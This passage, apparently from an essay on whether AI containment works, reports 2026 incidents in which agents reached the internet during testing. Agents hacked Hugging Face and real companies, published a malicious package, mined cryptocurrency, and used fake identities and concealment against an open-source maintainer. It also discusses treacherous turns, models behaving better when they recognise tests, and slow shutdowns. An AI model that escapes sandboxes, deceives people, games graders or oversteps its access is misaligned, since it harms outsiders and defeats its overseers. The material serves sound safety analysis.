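Such a study would have to be large. If 300 independent attempts produced no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts. The result would apply only to models about as persuasive as the one tested, so a laboratory would have to repeat the study as models improved.

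In another of Yudkowsky's untested variants, the AI player wins by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse, and a third party reads the chat to decide whether that happened. The drug laboratory would learn more from this test than from the switch, because its chemists hope to accept a molecule from the model and have no need to connect it to the internet.

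## How AI systems have reached the internet during development

The drug laboratory's model has no use for the internet, so the staff can keep its computer offline. Companies that build leading models have a harder choice, because they are training agents to browse the web, install software and work with other programs. Since December 2025, developers and testers have published several reports of models that reached external computers during training or testing. These reports are the best available evidence on whether the isolation the proposal assumes exists in practice.

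A model can get online in three ways. Its developers may give it access on purpose, they may think they have cut it off but leave a connection open by mistake, or the model may get past a restriction meant to keep it offline. Developers can avoid the first by not granting access and make the second less likely by checking their settings more carefully. Only the third is direct evidence about how well containment works.

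### Access that developers grant

Even a model with no web access usually runs on machines that have it. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that most developers train their models on online cloud computing services, as OpenAI does with Microsoft's. Their statement that AIs don't get internet access during training itself is out of date for at least one company. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a training run in May 2026 in which agents could reach web content through a centrally controlled service. Some tasks needed a browser or extra software, so the company varied the limits by task.

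The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its cybersecurity tests on the open internet so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice. Testers have a reasonable argument for allowing internet access, since a model that fails a test only because it couldn't download a tool may look less dangerous than it is.

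Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers won't keep their AIs in a box. They expect companies to connect their AIs to as much as possible, because an AI makes more money if it can read people's email and browse the web. They also observe that smaller developers attach each new model to every tool they can think of.

This partly describes what companies were already doing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that fifteen years earlier they answered the same question with the argument about concrete, not with a forecast that nobody would bother to build a box. As a forecast, the claim has held up well for finished products and for much training and testing. But developers still use boxes in some cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep certain tests in which a model practises breaking into computers off the internet, and both failed. Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits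 During Internal Tests* (2026) that Anthropic has since ended live web access in its internal evaluations.

### ROME and Claude Mythos Preview

The earliest case involves ROME, an experimental programming agent from a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. During reinforcement learning, ROME opened a connection to a computer outside the company's cloud and used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do these things, nor did its task require them, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The team said this happened outside the bounds of the intended sandbox, so the case most resembles one in which a model got past a restriction.

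The researchers noticed the mining only because the company's firewall detected strange activity from the training servers, according to heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. At first they took it for an ordinary break-in. The known harm was modest. The mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, the team wrote in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. The team responded by tightening the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* dates the first version of the team's paper to December 2025.

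ROME has 30 billion weights, which is small for a leading model, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require exceptional ability. ROME's case is also the hardest to explain, because mining cryptocurrency didn't help with its programming task, whereas an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is doing something its training rewards. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour spontaneously.

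Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier leading models, with a significant improvement at multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic's report on the model describes a test in which researchers told a sandboxed early version to try to escape and send a message to the person running the test. It did, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for. These posts are better evidence of the model's inclinations than the escape, which shows only what the model could do because the researchers requested it.

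Anthropic also monitored how the model behaved in use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, says that the model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 circumventions and 20 unauthorised transfers. The monitoring found no openly malicious actions and no long-running deception.

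### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet, with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it didn't plan to release.

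Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that mistakes in the tests had made some agents' tasks impossible to solve. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

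The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched. But by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the message board were taking part in the attack. One agent had been assigning work to hundreds of others, and some of them passed parts of it on. A laboratory that tests one model at a time would miss this, so its results might be a poor guide to how the same model behaves among many other agents.

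According to OpenAI, the agents got past its controls by exploiting a software flaw that nobody had known about. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they:

- ran code on 41 of its servers
- gained administrator-level access to one group of connected machines
- obtained passwords and similar credentials, along with limited internal data
- copied four private collections of code.

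The agents also broke into one other company's service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. It connected the activity to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face the next day, then made a public announcement on 21 July.

OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things for two months. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. By 26 May, agents were getting online during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Agents caused an outage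 on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

Some of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that was in training while the earlier message board and internet access existed. The model may have learned to look for such routes because they had once helped it. If so, a hole in the training environment can do damage even after it is closed.

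METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

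### Tests that were online by mistake

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began it on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests from the same outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and neither company knew.

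The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In each incident, Claude went looking for the flag on real computers:

- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted some records.
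- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install software written in the Python language. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

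Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. PyPI's security systems removed the package. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had been in touch with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. Here too, the instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment provided it.

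Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious. This is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but less so about what models do when they have internet access. The six runs in the first review were about one in 23,500, but most of the other runs probably never got online. A better estimate would require a set of tests in which every agent had access.

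### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, all with open internet access. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations, which AISI calls "unsanctioned actions".

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
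| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One in five is far higher than one in 23,500, but it shouldn't be read as a general rate for Mythos 5. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The exercise was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

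In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

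AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert. It also stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The agents didn't need to do either to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access.

According to OpenAI, the task instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the open internet. A human contractor would probably have understood that the exercise didn't include deceiving strangers, and AISI had assumed that models with safety training would too.

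### Less serious cases

In October 2026 Anthropic published another review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which sorts the cases into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

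The company says these cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than its earlier incidents. They are still relevant to the proposal because they look ordinary. Nobody had asked Claude to attack the form or the website. An agent with web access can affect the outside world just by filling in a form it should have left alone, and a laboratory that watches only for break-ins would miss this.

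OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access. METR (2026) reported in August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone else in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

These cases became public because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI looked for them and chose to report them. Developers that kept fewer records, or never searched them, would have nothing to disclose, so the list is poor evidence of which companies have had the most incidents.

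### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators give much the same explanation for the serious cases other than ROME. The agents were trying to complete the task, or at least to get a passing score. UK AISI says that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which an AI looked for bugs because they raised its score in a video game.

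In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers, although they could already produce the flag for any of their tasks. They had worked out how within hours of setting up their message board, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

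METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI are less clear, because Mythos 5 kept stating that the people and systems it was attacking were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted those statements and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its view, and it now thinks Mythos 5 was reckless and that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue.

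Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with different evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself looked less admirable after similar reruns, because it kept attacking in most of them.

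*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment at AISI. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to the summary it was working from, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with 16 additions.

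The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which counts against relying on instructions alone to contain a model. But the instruction prevented the attack in the other 22 runs, while the 16 pieces of evidence had prevented none. AISI's original agents never had such an instruction about the open internet.

Mythos 5 behaved worst of the seven models tested, but six of them frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment, which makes its good result hard to interpret. The bad results are also hard to interpret, because a model that says its surroundings are simulated is correct in these experiments and might act differently if the harm were real. Järviniemi and colleagues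 still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when it was attacking real people.

No investigator has reported that a model copied its own weights out in any of these cases. Anthropic states that Claude neither did so nor deliberately tried to escape in the three incidents the company disclosed in July. OpenAI's agents took code, credentials and data from Hugging Face. The absence of reported weight copying matters for the proposal because a developer can still delete a model whose weights haven't left its systems. It is weaker evidence about a model that wanted to survive, since copying weights would not have helped any of these agents find a flag.

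### Loss of control or poor security

Some people see these incidents as early examples of AI systems getting out of control. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* takes this view in its headline. AISI is more careful, but it says it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. On this view, it is little comfort that Mythos 5 was only trying to win an exercise, because the maintainer it tried to deceive was no better off and a more capable agent with the same habits might have succeeded.

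Others mainly see bad security. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that no model in Anthropic's incidents had decided to break out, and that the environment had accidentally misinformed the model. Willison (2026), a software developer, put the responsibility on AISI, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" while it had the safety filters turned off. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, a few commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models. That is hard to reconcile with the facts that the Hugging Face attack had a real victim and that AISI has no model to sell.

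The security reading fits Anthropic's four incidents well, and the company believes they wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. It also fits AISI's tests, although AISI had made a choice rather than a mistake. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because OpenAI had put a barrier in place, made repairs after finding that agents had got past it, and still lost control of its agents again a day after restarting the tests. The critics who say OpenAI should have used an air gap may be right, but a company can do a fair amount of ordinary security work and still end up with agents on the internet.

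An open connection made the attacks possible, but five of the seven models in AISI's exercise had the same connection and did not attack outsiders. Those five had only 44 runs between them and might have done something similar in a longer trial, but the gap between them and Mythos 5 suggests that the model matters as well as the network. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, and that model behaviour still needs study because people are giving models long tasks without supervision.

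Every agent in these cases ran on a machine with some route to the outside, so none of the cases tested an air gap or showed that a model could get out of the drug laboratory's disconnected computer. But they do show that staff can wrongly believe a computer is disconnected. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was offline because the company believed it was, and the January break-in went undiscovered until August.

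## Whether developers would detect the danger and stop the AI in time

Even a good box only gives people time to act. Developers will stop a dangerous AI in time only if the test reveals the danger, the staff are able to stop the AI before it does much harm, and someone with the authority to stop it decides to.

### An AI that behaves well until it no longer has to

The best-known reason to distrust a good test result is what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. In *Superintelligence* he describes an AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak it cooperates, because they would correct it or switch it off if it didn't. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it pursues the aims it had all along. Testers who watch a weak AI behave well therefore can't tell whether it shares their aims or is cooperating only until they can't stop it.

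Bostrom expects ordinary experience to make the danger harder to see. At first, and perhaps for years, smarter AI would be safer, with self-driving cars crashing less and drones misfiring less as they improved. Large industries would come to depend on AI, and the people who had warned of disaster would have been wrong many times. If an AI then behaved well in its sandbox, that would look like further evidence that smarter AI is safer.

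Reading the AI's thoughts might not help either, because an AI that expects people to read them has a reason to hide the incriminating ones. But it may be very hard to hide a plan while working on it, especially for an AI that has only just become clever enough to see a reason to hide it. The AI would also have to want something beyond its current task, understand that its makers are judging it, and keep deceiving them in every test, including any it doesn't recognise. Testing can catch an AI that fails at any of these.

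The philosopher John Danaher objects to the idea that a treacherous AI would behave exactly like a safe one. If it did, no amount of good behaviour could rule out treachery, and people would have to take seriously the possibility that an existing AI is already pretending.

Tests can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory gives its model an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being dangerous but clumsy, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and able to pass any test. Each test catches a clumsy model half the time. One clean result raises the chance that the model is safe to 84%, and ten raise it to 89%. A thousand more would leave it at 89%, because a dangerous model that has passed ten tests is almost certainly one that can pass them all. To narrow the possibilities further, the laboratory needs a different kind of evidence, such as an understanding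 of how the model works inside or a test that the model mistakes for real use.

The incidents of 2026 don't look like treacherous turns, because the models attacked outsiders while their developers could still switch them off, instead of waiting until the developers no longer could. Anthropic said it was "fairly confident" that the worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview came from trying to finish a task by unwanted means and not from a hidden goal, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. This is reassuring about those models, but it is weaker evidence that no model is waiting, since a model that waited successfully wouldn't appear in a list of incidents.

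### Models that recognise tests

An AI that behaves well only during tests has to know when it is being tested. Several measurements suggest that current models often suspect that they are. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The highest figure comes from an AISI test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which reports on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

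The difference between 29% and 96% doesn't show a rise, because the tests and the ways of counting were different. Anthropic has a measure that allows a fairer comparison. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

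A model that recognises a test isn't being dishonest, just as a learner driver isn't dishonest for knowing that the examiner is in the car. But the driving test shows only how that person drives next to an examiner. A model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave as it would anywhere else. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same either way. If a model had enough of this consistency, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, testers could trust their results however often it correctly guessed that it was being tested.

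A small experiment suggests that one recent model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate, that of Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

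If a model cheats in 34% of runs, the chance of seeing 20 clean runs is 0.66<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 4,000, so 20 clean runs would be strong evidence against a rate that high. If recognising the test lowers the rate to 7%, the chance rises to 0.93<sup>20</sup>, or about 23%, so a tester could easily see 20 clean runs from a model that, when nobody mentions a test, cheats a third of the time.

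The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it guess. The same work shows how a good result can mislead people. In a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, and assumed that the few runs marked as cheating were grading errors. On a closer look, peralice found that the grader was right, and that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code.

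Knowing about a test doesn't always make a model behave better, and a bad result is still worrying even if the model thought nothing was real, as Järviniemi and colleagues concluded about Mythos 5. A good result counts for less if the model knew it was being graded. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the situation in which it had attacked people, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement means the newer models are safer if it came from training, but it is much weaker evidence of safety if it came from awareness.

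One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates the environments in which people use models. But the most convincing test would involve real files and colleagues, and giving a contained AI access to those would open the channels that containment closes.

In 2026, OpenAI found that its tests of a model that could work alone for very long periods had missed some unwanted behaviour. The behaviour appeared only when a limited number of staff began using the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from what it had seen, retrained the model and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible behaviour.

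The drug laboratory has an advantage here because its model does the same work in a test as in use, reading about a disease and proposing a molecule. The chemists can mix questions they can already answer with questions they can't, and the model may be unable to tell which are which unless it memorized the answers in training. A model could still behave well until the stakes were high enough and then misbehave, but it would have to guess which question to do that on.

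### The run that continued for two and a half hours

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task in training gained limited internet access, which OpenAI had not intended, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

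OpenAI noticed this incident much faster than the attack on Hugging Face, which it learned about only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So detection had improved, and most of the delay now came after the alert. The reported behaviour was also mild, since the agent was asking a chatbot for help with its question, but an agent doing something worse would have had the same two and a half hours.

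Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced new safeguards on 18 August, and takes it as a sign that the safeguards were insufficient. The fast alert suggests that some of them worked, but the shutdown failed the first time anyone is known to have needed it, so it seems to offer little protection.

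OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), while the company investigated and strengthened its network restrictions.

OpenAI said that it would not resume training the model involved and would start a fresh run with additional work on alignment. This is close to the last step of the proposal, in which a developer gives up a model because of what it did. Abandoning a run wastes the computing time already spent, although it doesn't by itself erase the weights. A fresh run may also avoid carrying over whatever the old model learned from getting online.

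### How much a model can write before it stops

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers at once, so a large developer has to reach all of them to stop one. In November, OpenAI described a central system it had built to do this. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It also stops output if the system itself fails, whereas the failure in September left the agent running. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay occurs because the servers briefly store their permission to keep running, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

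The difference is easier to picture as text. Language models write in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, an assumed but convenient speed, the number of tokens is 100 times the number of seconds:

| Interval | Length | Tokens written by one model |
|---|---|---|
| September run, until the alert (at most) | 15 minutes | 90,000 |
| September run, until a person acknowledged the alert | 3 minutes | 18,000 |
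| September run, from then until somebody stopped it | 2.5 hours | 900,000 |
| Time OpenAI's August procedure gives staff to rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 180,000 |
| Control Room, from the decision until output stops | 35 seconds | 3,500 |

At that speed, the agent could have written about 675,000 words in two and a half hours, which is longer than *War and Peace*. In 35 seconds it could have written about 2,600 words, roughly the length of a magazine article.

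The improvement is smaller if the count starts when the agent first gets online, because the 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic system has decided to stop the job. If the September incident happened again, and a person acknowledged the alert after the same 18 minutes and pressed the button at once, the agent would have 18 minutes and 35 seconds, enough for 111,500 tokens. In September it had up to 168 minutes, enough for about a million tokens. The faster switch would therefore cut the total to about a ninth, although it is more than 250 times faster than the wait it replaces. An automatic system that decided to stop the job as soon as the alert appeared would save only the three minutes the person took to acknowledge it.

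The number of agents also matters. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. At the same assumed speed, that many agents would write 35 million tokens in 35 seconds, nearly 40 times what the single agent could have written in two and a half hours.

The amount of text an AI produces is only a rough measure of danger. An agent could write 900,000 tokens of reasoning about a search query, or send a damaging email in 200. In the drug laboratory, no switch would be fast enough to stop the model from writing a harmful design, because a molecule's structure usually fits on one line. But the laboratory hardly needs a fast switch, since the design stays on the isolated computer until a chemist decides to read it. Speed matters most for agents whose actions take effect before anyone reviews them.

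### Who decides to stop

The ability to shut an AI down quickly is useless if nobody is willing to use it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue and its position against competitors.

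Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails at this step. Their If Anyone Builds It website notes that AIs run in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to shut down systems that earn them revenue. They add that as long as the companies keep explaining away warnings, only the AIs' lack of ability prevents an escape.

Some events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 fit the concern that developers might not stop a dangerous AI in time. Before the attack on Hugging Face, staff let a test run continue despite a security alert, and the company restarted its tests within days of an outage its agents had caused.

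OpenAI's later conduct fits it less well. In late July the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest category of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. That framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Even so, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

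The September pause followed nine days later. On 28 September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is better evidence against the charge than either training pause, because OpenAI delayed a product based on what it knew about the model, without waiting for the model to attack somebody. But the company was under heavy public scrutiny, and one of its executives was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, so it is hard to know whether it would have made the same decision under less pressure.

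Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is unusual, and it matters because a company that stops only after an incident can't prevent the first one.

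All the training pauses with a known end were short, and OpenAI's customers could keep using its existing models. These pauses show that a developer will give up some time, which is a much smaller loss than giving up a finished model that people pay for. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to destroy a leading commercial product because of a test.

### What stopping costs

OpenAI says that pausing hurt its competitive position and that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

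A company that is short of computing power may also find a pause in training easier to accept if it can use the chips to serve customers. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The harder problem is that the company pays for a pause, while other people may suffer the damage that the pause prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a run costs a developer $2 million, that one alert in 20 is real, and that a real one leads to $50 million of damage if nobody acts. Ignoring an alert then causes $2.5 million of damage on average, so the developer ought to stop. But if it expects to pay for only half the damage, ignoring the alert costs it $1.25 million on average, and it saves money by letting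 the run continue. This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless or dishonest, if they find the argument for a false alarm slightly more convincing than an outsider would.

If every company paused, none would have to fear falling behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed such a pause with his staff in September, but Siddiqui notes that competitors may struggle to agree on one. Companies that coordinate also risk breaking competition law, and TechSpot reports that public calls by Altman and Amodei to slow development have already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit.

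Outside testers have less reason than the developer to dismiss a warning, but they need the developer's permission to test the AI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before release, and that test produced the 96% figure.

A developer could make warnings harder to explain away by deciding in advance which results would make it stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then judges by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions have been good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low. But each model is only a little more capable than the last, and he doubts this method would catch a dangerous change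 before it happened. He wants Anthropic to say what score on its biology tests would have triggered the next threshold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should need a documented safety argument before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, so that staff have to justify continuing rather than stopping. The drug laboratory could apply the same approach with little effort. Before the model produces anything, it could write down which results would require deleting the model, and give the decision to somebody who gains nothing from the drug. The same people may find it much harder to agree on such a rule after the model has designed a promising medicine.

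## What remains after a model is deleted

Suppose the drug laboratory's model produces a result that requires its deletion under the laboratory's written rule. The staff then have to erase everything that somebody could use to run the model again, and decide what to do about everything it has already produced.

### Erasing the model

The staff first have to find every copy of the finished weights, including backups and copies held by evaluators, cloud companies or research partners. They also have to find the intermediate versions from training, called checkpoints, and any modified versions, such as a compressed copy or one with extra training for a particular task.

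Checkpoints are easy to overlook because they look like unfinished work, but one from the last hours of training may behave almost exactly like the finished model. The laboratory can ask an outside evaluator to delete its copy of the weights, but it can't see whether the evaluator has forgotten a backup. A copy can also fit on a memory card. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, has 30 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight.

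If a laboratory stores the weights only in encrypted form from the start, it can make every stored copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, by destroying the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so this works only if nobody has saved the decrypted version.

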